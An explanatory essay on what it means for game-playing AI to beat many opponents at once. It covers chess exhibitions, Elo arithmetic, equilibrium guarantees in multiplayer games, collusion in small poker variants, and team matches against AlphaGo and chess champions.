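# Superhuman AI against many opponents at once: what has been shown and what it implies

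## What it means to beat many players at once

Over the past three decades, computer programs have overtaken the best human players at chess, Go, poker and other games. People often make the stronger claim that an artificial intelligence could beat a whole group of top players at the same time. When a poker program called Pluribus defeated professionals in 2019, for example, Engadget ran the headline *Facebook and CMU's poker AI beat five pros at once*. Some people also take such victories as a sign of wider strategic power. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum essay about the leading chess program, uses that program's dominance over every human to argue that an AI could win "a fight for control of the future".

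The phrase "at once" can describe at least four kinds of contest, which differ in what the opponents can do to help each other.

### Four contests

In a simultaneous exhibition, one player plays separate games against many opponents at the same time. An example is a grandmother playing noughts and crosses with four grandchildren, each on a separate sheet of paper. The children cannot help each other, and the result of one game does not affect the others. The games are linked only because the grandmother has to divide her attention among them.

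Several players can also face one opponent as a consulting team, discussing their moves and playing one side of a single game. Five Go professionals did this in 2017 against DeepMind's program AlphaGo. The lone opponent has only one game to think about, but the team can pool its knowledge and catch its own mistakes.

A shared-table game is one game with three or more sides, each playing for itself. Buyers who submit sealed bids for the same house are in such a game. They all compete with each other, and none has a special reason to hurt the strongest bidder. Pluribus won in this kind of game, and the five professionals at its table were competing with each other as well as with the program.

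Finally, some games let players make deals. In the board game Risk, two players who fear a third can agree not to fight along their shared border and to attack him together. They then form a coalition, which is two or more sides that coordinate against another. Diplomacy, a game of negotiation between the European powers of the early twentieth century, depends almost entirely on such deals. Looking strong can hurt a player in these games, because pulling ahead gives everyone else a reason to unite against them.

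Game theory distinguishes the contests on this list that consist of two-player zero-sum games from those with three or more sides in one game. In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses add up to zero. Chess fits this definition if half a point is subtracted from each score, because the two players always share exactly one point. They have nothing to negotiate about, since one can gain only if the other loses. A simultaneous exhibition is a set of such games, and a match against a consulting team is a single one. Six-player poker is also zero-sum, ignoring the house's cut, but any two players could still profit together at the expense of the other four. Whether they would do so depends on what the rules allow and how the players choose to act.

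### What the exhibition costs a human

In an ordinary chess exhibition, the boards stand in a ring or in rows. The exhibitor usually plays White on every board and walks from one to the next, making one move at each. Each opponent must reply when the exhibitor returns. Most opponents are club players below master strength.

If an exhibitor plays 19 boards and spends twenty seconds at each, a full lap takes a little over six minutes. Each opponent can spend that time on a single position, while the exhibitor has twenty seconds to recall the position and choose a move. The exhibitor also tires, and because weaker opponents tend to lose early, the strongest resistance comes at the end. By then, however, the laps are shorter, so the remaining opponents have less time to think.

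Edinburgh Chess Club's *The Results are in…* (2026) gives a typical case. In September 2026 the club champion, Neil Berry, played 19 members at once and scored 13.5 points, with thirteen wins, one draw and five losses. Berry is a FIDE Master, a title two steps below grandmaster. He opened with the king's pawn on every board, though he usually prefers the queen's pawn in serious games. The club called the score excellent, and it was by the standards of the format, even though the strongest player in the room lost 26 per cent of his games.

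Stronger opponents call for a different format, the clock display, in which each game runs on an ordinary chess clock and the exhibitor's time runs down on several boards at once. ChessBase's *Vincent Keymer plays simultaneous exhibition at the magnificent Vienna State Opera* (2026) describes one that Keymer, one of Germany's leading grandmasters, gave on 12 June 2026. He had only four opponents, but two were FIDE Masters like Berry and two were International Masters, one title higher.

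By comparison, Daniel Dardha, a young Belgian grandmaster, set a record for clock displays in June 2025. He faced 50 opponents and took 47.5 points, according to ChessBase's *Daniel Dardha sets new world record in clock simul* (2025). In 2010, the Israeli grandmaster Alik Gershon played 523 people over eighteen and a half hours and lost to eleven of them. These larger numbers do not make Keymer's four boards the easier task, because the number of boards is a poor measure of difficulty unless the strength of the opponents is also known.

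Playing several opponents at once is a handicap, but Kasparov once scored better against four strong players together than his rating predicted for one-on-one games. The Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. A player rated 200 points higher should take about 75 per cent of the points, with a draw counting as half. The Independent's chess column, *Games*, applied this to a display in which Kasparov, rated just over 2800, played four members of the Israeli national team who averaged just over 2600. In normal one-on-one play he could have expected a little over 75 per cent. Playing all four together, twice, he won six games and drew two, which is 87.5 per cent.

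The column attributed this to intimidation. Eight games are far too few to show that playing four people at once made Kasparov better. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, studied a longer series of his simultaneous displays, against teams of about half a dozen grandmasters, and found that he played only slightly worse than in tournaments. They concluded that top players depend more on recognising familiar patterns than on calculating ahead, since such displays leave little time for calculation.

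However, preparation before the event may have made up for some of the lost thinking time. ChessBase recounts that Kasparov lost a simultaneous exhibition against a Hamburg team in the 1980s. A little over a year later, he spent two days studying his opponents' games on an Atari home computer and beat a nominally stronger Hamburg team 7–1. He then regularly prepared this way for national teams. Since a player who has studied every opponent has done some of the thinking in advance, the small drop that Gobet and Simon measured probably understates how much divided attention hurts an unprepared player.

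### Why software does not pay this cost

An operator can run a separate copy of a chess engine (a program that calculates chess moves) for each game, each on its own processor. Every copy then plays exactly as it would if its game were the only one, without getting tired or confusing one position with another. For an engine, beating twenty grandmasters in one afternoon is therefore the same achievement as beating them one at a time on twenty different days.

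When a human plays twenty boards at once, the feat is impressive mostly because handling them simultaneously is hard. An engine can do this with more hardware, so the only interesting question is how strong it is on each board.

One computer serving all the boards would have to divide its time, as Kasparov did, but engines need very little time. CCRL (2026), a group of testers that runs chess programs against each other and publishes ratings, compiles one of its main lists from games in which each program gets the equivalent of two minutes, plus one second per move, on a desktop chip from 2013. A sixty-move game at that pace uses three minutes of the program's time. In the ninety minutes or more that a grandmaster has for a serious game, the same machine could play about thirty such games. However, the opposing programs in those tests are just as short of time, whereas a grandmaster would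 have a full clock. The engine's advantage in strength would have to make up for the grandmaster's extra time.

Running more copies of an AI helps only when there are separate games for them to play. Against a team that consults on its moves, there is only one game, so extra copies have nothing to play. At a shared table, an operator could fill several seats with copies, as in a Pluribus experiment with five copies and one human, but then the human is the one facing many opponents. Copies also share every weakness, so an opponent who finds a flaw in one has found it in all of them.

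Machines did not always win exhibitions. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat every one. Karsten Müller, who later became a grandmaster, operated one of the machines, as he recalls in his book with Schaeffer on chess between humans and computers.

### What "superhuman" means, and how wide the gap is in chess

A system is superhuman at a game if it plays better than the best humans under stated conditions, including the rules, time limit, hardware and format. A result under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

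An engine can be superhuman, in the sense that it beats any human alive over a whole game, and still misjudge some positions badly. The forum essay on Stockfish describes a position in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but cannot break through, while Black can move his king back and forth forever. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close enough to the fifty-move rule, which ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. A reader replied that the developers could probably fix this, but that such positions are so rare that the added strength had not been worth the added complexity.

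The way programs reach this level has changed. Deep Blue combined a very fast search with knowledge that grandmasters had helped write down. Many later systems rely on self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, starting with only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in all three. Pluribus also trained by self-play. Self-play suits games because a game has fixed rules and a clear result, and a computer can easily play it millions of times. Few situations outside games have all three properties.

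ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as still first among humans in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, his lowest since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura follow 12 points behind. Carlsen also holds the human record of 2882. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on CCRL's May 2026 list for ordinary chess at fast time limits. Subtracting the ratings gives Stockfish a lead of 988 points over Carlsen today and 910 over Carlsen at his peak. The forum essay used a more cautious 3700 for Stockfish and still calculated odds of about 100 to 1. It added that Carlsen's one expected point in a hundred games would almost certainly come from two draws.

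These subtractions are less reliable than they look. Elo ratings have meaning only as differences between players in the same pool. If CCRL added 500 points to every program's rating, its predictions about games between programs would stay the same, but the apparent lead over Carlsen would grow by 500. CCRL's May list is based on nearly two million games by 2,782 programs, with no humans among them. Ratings also vary between engine lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, a difference of 264 points, with both lists covering forms of chess with shuffled starting positions. Banks advises readers to consult other lists as well.

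The figure of "about 900 to 1,000 points" is rough, but the gap is very large even if that figure is off. According to the forum essay, the engine Komodo beat Nakamura in November 2020 despite starting two pawns down, and Nakamura is still within 12 points of the top of the human list. On each of the two September lists, at least four rival engines are within thirty points of Stockfish.

### The exhibition that nobody seems to have staged

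There appears to be no report of a single chess engine playing several top grandmasters at once. That is weak evidence that it never happened, since a sponsor's evening or an online stunt could easily have gone unrecorded, but it means the popular image of one machine beating a room full of elite players is not based on any well-known match.

The closest events were two team matches in Bilbao, in which three programs played three grandmasters in one-on-one games, with the scores added up. ChessBase's *Bilbao Man vs Machine* describes the first, held in October 2004 against Veselin Topalov (then fifth in the world), Ruslan Ponomariov and the teenager Sergey Karjakin. Hydra ran on a 16-processor machine in Abu Dhabi, another program on a computer in Swindon, and Fritz on a notebook in the playing hall. A year later Hydra, Junior and Fritz beat Ponomariov, Alexander Khalifman and Rustam Kasimdzhanov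 8–4, though Ponomariov won a game against Fritz. ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) counts the 2005 match among the last top-level contests of its kind.

The organisers probably lost interest because the outcome was no longer in doubt. By 2015, interest had shifted to handicap games, in which the stronger side starts with less material or a worse position. *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015) presented a series of these as a way to make a mismatch worth watching.

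The lack of an exhibition hardly matters for separate games of chess, because an engine that beats each grandmaster alone will also beat them when it plays them all at once. One-on-one wins don't settle the other three contests, because the opponents can share ideas, get in each other's way or gang up. The remaining questions are which of the four contests AI has won and what a win shows beyond the game.

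## What probability and game theory predict

### The chance of a clean sweep

The Elo formula converts a difference in ratings into an expected score. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Stockfish, cautiously rated at 3700, leads Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 by 818 points. Since 818/400 is 2.045 and 10^2.045 is about 111, the odds are about 111 to 1 and the expected score E is about 0.991.

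The chance that such an engine wins every game of a large exhibition also depends on how often games are drawn. If there are no draws, the engine wins each game with probability 0.991, and its chance of winning them all is 0.991 raised to the power of the number of boards. That is about 91 per cent for 10 boards and 41 per cent for 100.

If the engine never loses, every game it fails to win is a draw. A draw gives up only half a point, so the engine must draw twice as many games as it lost before to keep the same average score. It then wins 98.2 per cent of its games, and its chance of a clean sweep falls to about 84 per cent for 10 boards and 16 per cent for 100. Top-level chess is probably closer to this case, because a grandmaster who avoids losing to an engine will usually draw.

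The ratings in the previous section also allow larger leads, of 910 points over Carlsen's peak and 988 over his current rating. The same formula gives:

| Lead | Expected score | 10 wins from 10, no draws | 100 from 100, no draws | 10 from 10, no losses | 100 from 100, no losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 818 | 99.1% | 91% | 41% | 84% | 16% |
| 910 | 99.5% | 95% | 59% | 90% | 35% |
| 988 | 99.7% | 97% | 71% | 93% | 51% |

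From the first row to the last, the expected score over 100 games rises by only about half a point, but an engine that never loses becomes three times as likely to win all 100. Engine and human ratings come from separate pools, so an error of 170 points is quite possible and the sweep figures are only rough. They also understate the engine's chances in any real event, because a hundred players of Carlsen's peak strength do not exist. Against a hundred grandmasters rated 2650, the 3700-rated engine that never loses would have about a 62 per cent chance of winning every game.

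Winning every game is therefore a poor test of strength. An engine that wins 99 of 100 games and draws the other has done about as well as the formula predicts.

### When the boards are not independent

Multiplying the chances of winning each board assumes that the results are independent. If the opponents share an exploit, the results are not independent, and the calculated chance of a sweep can be too high or too low.

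An engine whose only weakness is one bad opening line might win every game on the 99.1 per cent of days when nobody in the room knows the line, and lose every game on the other 0.9 per cent, when somebody has found it and told everyone. Its expected score per game is still 99.1 per cent, so the average score alone cannot distinguish it from an engine with the same average whose results are independent across boards. However, its chance of a clean sweep is also 99.1 per cent, whether there are ten boards or a thousand. Its chance of losing all ten games on ten boards is 0.9 per cent, compared with less than one in 10^20 if the boards were independent and had no draws.

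This matters more for software than for humans because copies of a program share every weakness. Researchers have found such exploits in very strong Go programs. In practice, a shared exploit would also lower the average, because a program earns its rating mostly against opponents who don't know the exploit.

Opponents can also link the boards on purpose. Suppose the exhibitor plays White on board one and Black on board two. The opponent on board two waits for the exhibitor's first move on board one and copies it. The exhibitor replies on board two, and the opponent on board one copies that reply. If they continue, the exhibitor is really playing against itself and will score exactly one point from the two games. Two beginners could do this to any engine, raising their combined score from almost nothing to half the available points without getting any better at chess. The trick fails if the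 exhibitor plays White on every board or the organisers stop opponents from passing moves.

### Dividing one computer between the boards

If one computer plays every board, each doubling in the number of boards halves the search time per board. If each halving lowers the computer's rating by r points, then playing n boards lowers it by r × log2(n) points. Ten boards require about 3.3 halvings and 100 boards about 6.6.

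The value of r depends on the engine, the time limit and the opposition. If r were 60 points, for illustration, playing ten boards would reduce the engine's 818-point lead by about 200 points to about 619, and playing a hundred would reduce it by about 400 to about 419. Its expected scores would be 97 and 92 per cent. The engine would still win the exhibition easily, but its chance of winning all 100 games would be about one in 5,000, even if no games were drawn. It would lose its whole lead on 100 boards only if r reached 123 points per halving.

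Even this estimate overstates the loss, because the engines' ratings come from very fast games. As calculated in the previous section, the machine behind CCRL's fast list could play about thirty such games in the ninety minutes that a grandmaster has for one. An engine playing on thirty boards would therefore have as much thinking time per game as it had when it was rated. On a hundred boards, that time would be halved about 1.7 times, which would lower the engine's rating by roughly 100 points at the assumed rate, a small part of its lead.

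### Why equilibrium play is safe against one opponent

Ratings summarise past results, so they cannot rule out that a new opponent with a new idea will win. Game theory gives a stronger guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), which introduced Pluribus, explains that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on each side.

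In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Against this strategy, every option wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third, so even an opponent who knows the strategy cannot do better than break even on average.

Suppose both players start at equilibrium in a fair game, so each averages zero. By the definition of equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by switching to another strategy. Since the two players' results add up to zero, the switch cannot make the first player lose. If μ* is the first player's equilibrium strategy, ν is any strategy for the opponent and U is the first player's average payoff, then the lowest value of U(μ*, ν) over all ν is zero.

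Equilibrium play does not guarantee winning by a large margin. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will only break even against an opponent who always chooses Rock. Switching to Paper would win, but the opponent could then switch to Scissors. In complicated games, equilibrium play tends to win in practice because human opponents make mistakes that lose money or material even against a player who isn't trying to exploit them.

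The guarantee also holds against a team whose members consult each other. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) notes that game theorists can treat a team as a single player if its members have the same payoff and can fully coordinate their strategies. Five professionals may play better by discussing their decisions than any of them would alone, but on average they still can't beat an opponent who plays an exact equilibrium.

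The guarantee also covers separate games, even when the opponents conspire, because the average total score is the sum of the average scores on each board, whether or not the boards are independent. The two beginners who pass moves between boards hold the exhibitor to an even score, which is the best the guarantee allows them. The guarantee requires each copy of the program to make its own random choices. If two copies playing rock-paper-scissors used the same random numbers, an opponent could see one copy's throw and use it to beat the other.

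However, the guarantee holds only for exact equilibrium strategies, and nobody has computed one for chess or Go. According to Brown and Sandholm, every superhuman program for two-player zero-sum games up to 2019 came from an attempt to approximate an equilibrium. An approximation may beat every human in ordinary play and still have weaknesses that an opponent could find by searching for them.

### What changes with a third player

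The argument for the guarantee fails with three players. An opponent who switches strategy still cannot gain, but the first player can now lose, because the money may go to the other opponent. Two opponents might also switch together, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium only considers players who switch alone.

With three or more players, the zero-sum condition also no longer makes a game much easier to solve. Brown and Sandholm note that any two-player game can become a three-player zero-sum game if a dummy player is added who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the other players' combined gains or losses. If two people can earn $10 each by cooperating, the dummy loses $20 when they do, and the two have as much reason to cooperate as before. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is therefore at least as hard as finding one for two players whose interests only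 partly conflict, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. In 2019 the best complete algorithm could only handle games with a handful of strategies per player.

Even if a program could find an equilibrium, the other players might have found a different one. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this equilibrium selection problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously choose points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such arrangements.

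If the ring is a clock face, three sellers could stand at 12, 4 and 8, or at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. Suppose Anna picks the first arrangement and stands at 12, Ben picks the second and stands at 1, and Carla picks the third and stands at 6. Each has correctly worked out an equilibrium and played a part in it, but Anna and Ben are next to each other, and either would do better by moving. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

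Self-play has a similar weakness. A program that trains against copies of itself learns what works when everyone behaves as it does. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a game in which thirty players each choose A, B or C. If more than a fifth of them choose A, B is the best choice and C the worst. Otherwise C is the best choice. The researchers fixed 29 opponents at a mixture of about 40 per cent A and 60 per cent B, with almost no C. B was therefore the best choice, and it earned 1 point per game. All the self-play methods they tried settled on C, which is best once copies of the program have abandoned A, and lost 12.67 points per game. This happened although some of the methods began training from the opponents' actual strategy.

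Ge and colleagues designed the game to have this effect, so it does not show how often self-play fails in games people actually play. Self-play worked very well for Pluribus in poker and poorly in some versions of Diplomacy. Ge and colleagues argue that success in one multiplayer game gives no assurance of success in another.

### Two against one at heads or tails

A three-player game shows what a coalition can do. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and all three reveal their choices together. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. Ge and colleagues use the same game at half the stakes and trace it to von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory.

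If everyone plays independently at random, each player averages zero. All three match with probability 1/4, and then no one gains or loses. A given player is the odd one out with probability 1/4 and loses 2. The same player is in the majority of two with probability 1/2 and gains 1. The average is −2/4 + 1/2 = 0.

Now let two of the players become partners who want to take as much as possible from the third, but who have no way to coordinate their random choices. The first shows heads with probability a and the second, independently, with probability b. If the third player shows tails, then

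- the partners differ with probability a + b − 2ab, and the third player gains 1;
- both partners show heads with probability ab, and the third player loses 2.

The third player's average is therefore a + b − 4ab. Because ab is at most (a + b)²/4, the average is at least (a + b) − (a + b)². This cannot be negative if the partners lean towards tails overall, so that a + b is at most 1. If they lean towards heads, the third player shows heads instead and the same calculation applies. For example, when both partners show heads 40 per cent of the time, a third player who always shows tails makes an average of 0.16 per round.

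However, this protection requires the third player to know which way the partners lean. If both partners always show heads, a third player who chooses at random is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. The equilibrium strategy of playing at random is therefore not safe. Ge and colleagues proved that in some multiplayer games no fixed strategy secures an equal share, even when all the opponents play identically. To secure one, the player has to learn what the opponents are doing, and the opponents must not change their play too quickly.

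Finally, suppose the partners share a coin that the third player cannot see. Before every round they flip it, and both show whatever comes up. Heads and tails are equally likely every time, so the third player has no pattern to learn. Whichever side it chooses, it is wrong half the time and loses 2 each time it is wrong. Even a superhuman player would therefore lose an average of 1 per round, and each partner would gain half of that.

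Partners who coordinate imperfectly get part of this advantage. If they match with probability m, and are equally likely to match on either side, the third player's average is 1 − 2m per round. Independent coins would match 50 per cent of the time, making the average zero. At 75 per cent, the third player loses 0.5 per round. The advantage also depends on how well the partners keep their coin secret. If they always match but the third player can guess the coin correctly 60 per cent of the time, the third player loses 0.8 per round rather than 1.

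If players can make side payments, the third player's one way out is to break up the partnership. Each partner is making 0.5 per round, so the third player could offer one of them an extra 0.2 per round to change sides. The new ally would then make 0.7, the third player would make 0.3 instead of losing 1, and the abandoned partner would have good reason to make a better offer. No such deal is stable, because whoever is left out can always outbid someone. A player who can't gain any advantage by choosing heads or tails could therefore still gain a large one by bargaining, which is roughly the situation in Diplomacy.

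### What a shared coin is worth

Game theorists have studied teams like these partners since at least 1997, when von Stengel and Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* analysed a team with a common payoff that faces a single adversary. The team members randomise independently, using the combination of strategies that gives them the best result against the adversary's best reply. At heads or tails, that best result is zero. Schulman and Vazirani's *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (2019) gives the main result of the 1997 paper: any such combination of team strategies, with a suitable reply by the adversary, forms a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. No team member can then gain by deviating alone, even though the team would do better with a shared coin.

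Lecture notes by Farina (2021), *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, distinguish teams by how much their members can communicate. If they can talk privately during play, they are effectively one player, like the consulting team above. If they can never communicate, they are in the position von Stengel and Koller studied. Many real teams, such as bridge partners and colluding poker players, are in between. They can agree on tactics beforehand but have to stay silent once play begins.

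Farina describes the intermediate case with envelopes. Before the game, the team writes several complete plans, each specifying what every member does in every situation, and seals them in separate envelopes. Just before play, the team picks an envelope at random and everyone follows the plan inside. The members can do this without meeting if they can all see the same clock, because each can feed the time into the same random number generator and arrive at the same envelope. The partners at heads or tails could therefore match every time even if they were banned from talking at the table.

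He also works through a slightly different coin game. An opponent and two team members each turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 from the opponent if all three pennies match. If the team members randomise independently and the opponent knows their probabilities, their best strategy is to flip fair coins, which wins a quarter of the time. If the opponent has to commit to probabilities first, the team can win at least half the time by both choosing the opponent's more likely side, or the same side as each other if the opponent plays 50/50. So it matters who commits first, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. A shared coin removes this difference because it lets the team win half the time even when the team commits first.

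Larger teams can lose much more by not having a shared coin. Schulman and Vazirani calculated that the worst possible loss for a team of k players is 1 − 2^(1−k) when payoffs range from −1 to 1, the game is otherwise even and every player has two choices. The loss is 0.5 for a team of two and about 0.94 for a team of five, where the largest conceivable loss is 1. In their example the members do well only when they all choose the same side, and five separate coins all come up heads on average once in 32 tries. A crowd of opponents who cannot coordinate may therefore be much weaker than the same crowd with a common plan, though the loss will rarely be this large in ordinary games.

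### Collusion in small poker games

Heads or tails leaves no room for skill, so it exaggerates what a coalition can achieve, and poker is a better test. Farina, Celli and colleagues computed strategies for two players who collude against a third in simplified versions of poker (*Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, 2018). The colluders share their winnings and agree on a plan beforehand, but they cannot talk during play. They can still pass information through their bets, for example by agreeing in advance that a certain bet means a high card.

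In the smaller game, three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and receives one card. There is one round of betting, with bets of one chip, and the highest card among the players who haven't folded wins. The larger game, Leduc poker, has two betting rounds and a shared card. The figures below are the average winnings per hand, in chips, that the computed team strategies guarantee against the lone opponent's best play. A negative figure means the team could lose on average.

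| Game | Lone player acts first | Acts second | Acts third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.037 | 0.022 | −0.047 |
| Kuhn, 7 cards | 0.057 | 0.027 | −0.025 |
| Leduc, 9 cards | 0.153 | 0.053 | −0.041 |
| Leduc, 12 cards | 0.083 | −0.029 | −0.190 |

The lone player's position matters a great deal. Acting last is an advantage in Kuhn poker because the last player has seen what the others did, and in the versions with four to seven cards this advantage more than made up for the collusion. Rotating the lone player through the three seats separates the effect of collusion from that of position. Three equal players who didn't collude would then each break even. Against the colluders in the seven-card version, the lone player loses at least two chips per hundred hands on average, however well it plays.

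This disadvantage is real but small compared with the heads-or-tails game, where the third player loses 1 every round. A lone player with a large enough skill advantage could easily overcome it, because the colluders would have to play almost perfectly to win the amount their strategies guarantee. Human colluders would probably play well short of that standard.

The Leduc figures are less conclusive. When the strategies for both sides played each other, the team won 0.23, 0.21 and 0.15 chips per hand in the nine-card version, depending on the seat. The team's guaranteed results were much lower, which shows that the calculation was still some way from the optimum. Farina and colleagues wrote that the team came out level or ahead in almost all the games, but this relies on the more favourable head-to-head results. The guarantees are clearly positive in 11 of the 21 combinations of game and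 seat tested.

They also measured the benefit of planning in advance, using Kuhn poker with the lone player in the second seat. In the seven-card version, colluders won 0.020 chips per hand when they randomised independently and 0.033 when they followed a common plan. Across the versions with four to seven cards, planning increased their winnings by about 40 to 80 per cent. The solver did not prove within its 15-hour limit that it had found the best independent strategies, so the true benefit may be smaller.

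All of these games are far smaller than real poker, and even the nine-card Leduc game took more than a day without reaching the highest accuracy the researchers aimed for. The group later published faster methods in *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*. But we can't tell from games with a few cards and one bet size how much five colluding professionals could win from a program at a full table.

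### When a shared table is nearly safe

Theory offers little protection with three or more players, so it is puzzling that a program trained by self-play could do well at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright (2023) suggest an explanation in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Some multiplayer games can be split into two-player games, so that each player's total is the sum of their results against each opponent. If the equilibrium strategies for the whole game are also close to equilibrium in each two-player game, the two-player guarantee approximately holds, and a strategy learned by self-play cannot do much worse against new opponents than it did in training.

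Splitting into two-player games is not enough by itself, as they show with a game of attack and defence that splits this way. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can either defend or relax. Attacking someone who is relaxed, or who is attacking somebody else, wins a fixed amount. If players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes, nobody can gain by changing alone. Player 1, for example, could switch targets and win from player 0, but would lose the same amount to player 2. If players 1 and 2 both switch at once, each of them wins and player 0 loses twice. Player 0 would have been safe by defending, but a program that only learned an equilibrium could have learned to relax instead.

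From experiments with Leduc poker, MacQueen and Wright concluded that self-play there ends up in a part of the game that closely resembles a well-behaved set of two-player contests. If full-size poker is similar, that would help explain why self-play succeeds at it. Their guarantee, however, assumes that the opponents do not coordinate their random choices. Such coordination wouldn't matter in a game that split perfectly into two-player contests, because a player's result against each opponent would depend only on how that opponent played. But Farina and colleagues' colluders seem to have won extra chips by planning, which suggests that even Kuhn poker does not split up perfectly.

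Random seating can also help. Ge and colleagues showed that playing opponents drawn at random from a large pool is almost the same as playing opponents who all use the pool's average strategy. For a six-player game with payoffs between −1 and 1 and a pool of 10,000 people, the difference is at most 0.0032 per game. The average strategy of such a large pool also changes slowly, so a program has time to learn it and can then secure at least an equal share in the long run. An online card room with random seating fits these conditions quite well. A small panel of professionals who play the same program for days fits them less well, because the professionals can adapt to the program, and a coalition that chooses its own seats does not fit them at all.

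## Matches against experts who consult as one side

No chess or Go program plays an exact equilibrium, so theory doesn't rule out that a consulting team could beat one. How much consulting strengthens a team therefore has to be measured. The best-known test against a superhuman program lasted one game.

### Five professionals against AlphaGo

On 26 May 2017, five Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China. Zhou Ruiyang, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing had all won world titles. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* gives the format's technical name as "Consultation Go". The five had their own study board, where they could try variations before choosing a move. AlphaGo won by resignation after 254 moves, and in the Federation's view the team never had a chance.

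The players do not seem to have taken the match very seriously. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from a DeepMind report, describes them as light-hearted and their style as "very balanced". Chen said that Go is usually an individual game, and that playing as a team was new to him and took a lot of coordination. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said the day wasn't really about winning or losing. A team with months of practice at deciding together might have played better.

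AlphaGo's win over the team shows very little about how much consulting helps. Suppose each professional, playing alone, would have beaten AlphaGo once in a hundred games. The team would then lose 99 per cent of the time if consulting added nothing, 97 per cent if it added 200 rating points, and 91 per cent even if it added 400.

This one game can't rule out that the two sides were equally strong, since an equal team would lose half its games. AlphaGo's other results make equality implausible. It had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016 and many leading professionals online under the name "Master", and earlier that week it had twice beaten Ke Jie, the world number one.

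Measuring the effect of consulting would have required each professional to play the same version of AlphaGo alone, and the team to play it many times. That never happened, because the summit was AlphaGo's last match event, as DeepMind's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) announced.

### Two chess champions against the public

Chess champions have faced much larger teams of much weaker players. In 1999 Kasparov played White against "the World", more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each of Black's moves by online plurality vote. Three years earlier Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a team of online voters. To prevent another rout, the host, Microsoft, recruited four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves before each vote, and set up a discussion forum. Each side made one move every two days.

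Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game. The World owed much of its strength to one of the four analysts, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She collected the forum's suggestions and refutations in a tree of variations, and players much stronger than her began sending her their ideas. The voters chose the move she recommended every time from the 10th move to the 50th, twice by a margin of less than one percentage point.

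Later computer analysis proved that the position after the 50th move was a draw. On move 54 another analyst, the grandmaster Étienne Bacrot, recommended a move that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's move, which lost by force. Nobody fully understood this endgame at the time, and the chess programs that the World had relied on earlier gave useless advice about it. Kasparov also occasionally consulted two colleagues, so the match was not strictly one player against many.

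Carlsen faced a similar team in April and May 2025. More than 143,000 people took part, according to TarjeiJS's Chess.com report *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Five coaches, including a grandmaster, provided analysis and guidance. The team voted on each move, and each side had 24 hours to play, according to Newser's *A Stunning Result in 'Magnus Carlsen vs. the World'* (2025). The game used Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, making memorised openings useless. It ended in a draw after 32 moves, when the team forced a repetition.

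The 143,000 participants cast 508,000 votes in total, or about 16,000 per move, so on average only about one in nine voted on each move. On move five, 35 per cent of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and it came within 700 votes of winning. Carlsen said afterwards that he had been slightly better early on but had then played imprecisely, and that his opponents had not given him "a single chance" after that.

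One draw doesn't show that the crowd was as strong as Carlsen. He drew a similar game against a Norwegian newspaper's readers in 2002, when he was 11. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World on Chess.com* (2025) notes that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat a team of 70,000 in an earlier match on the same site. There is also no way to check how many of the 143,000 people used a chess engine, although the vote on move five suggests that many of them were not copying one at that point.

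### Why a vote differs from a discussion

A voter who sees why a move loses still has only one vote, the same as a voter who missed it. In a discussion, that person can show the others the losing line so they can check it.

Suppose five professionals are considering a tempting move that loses, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing the reason it loses. If they vote without talking, they play the move only when at least three miss the reason, which happens 5.8 per cent of the time. If they talk first, they play it only when all five miss the reason, which happens 0.03 per cent of the time.

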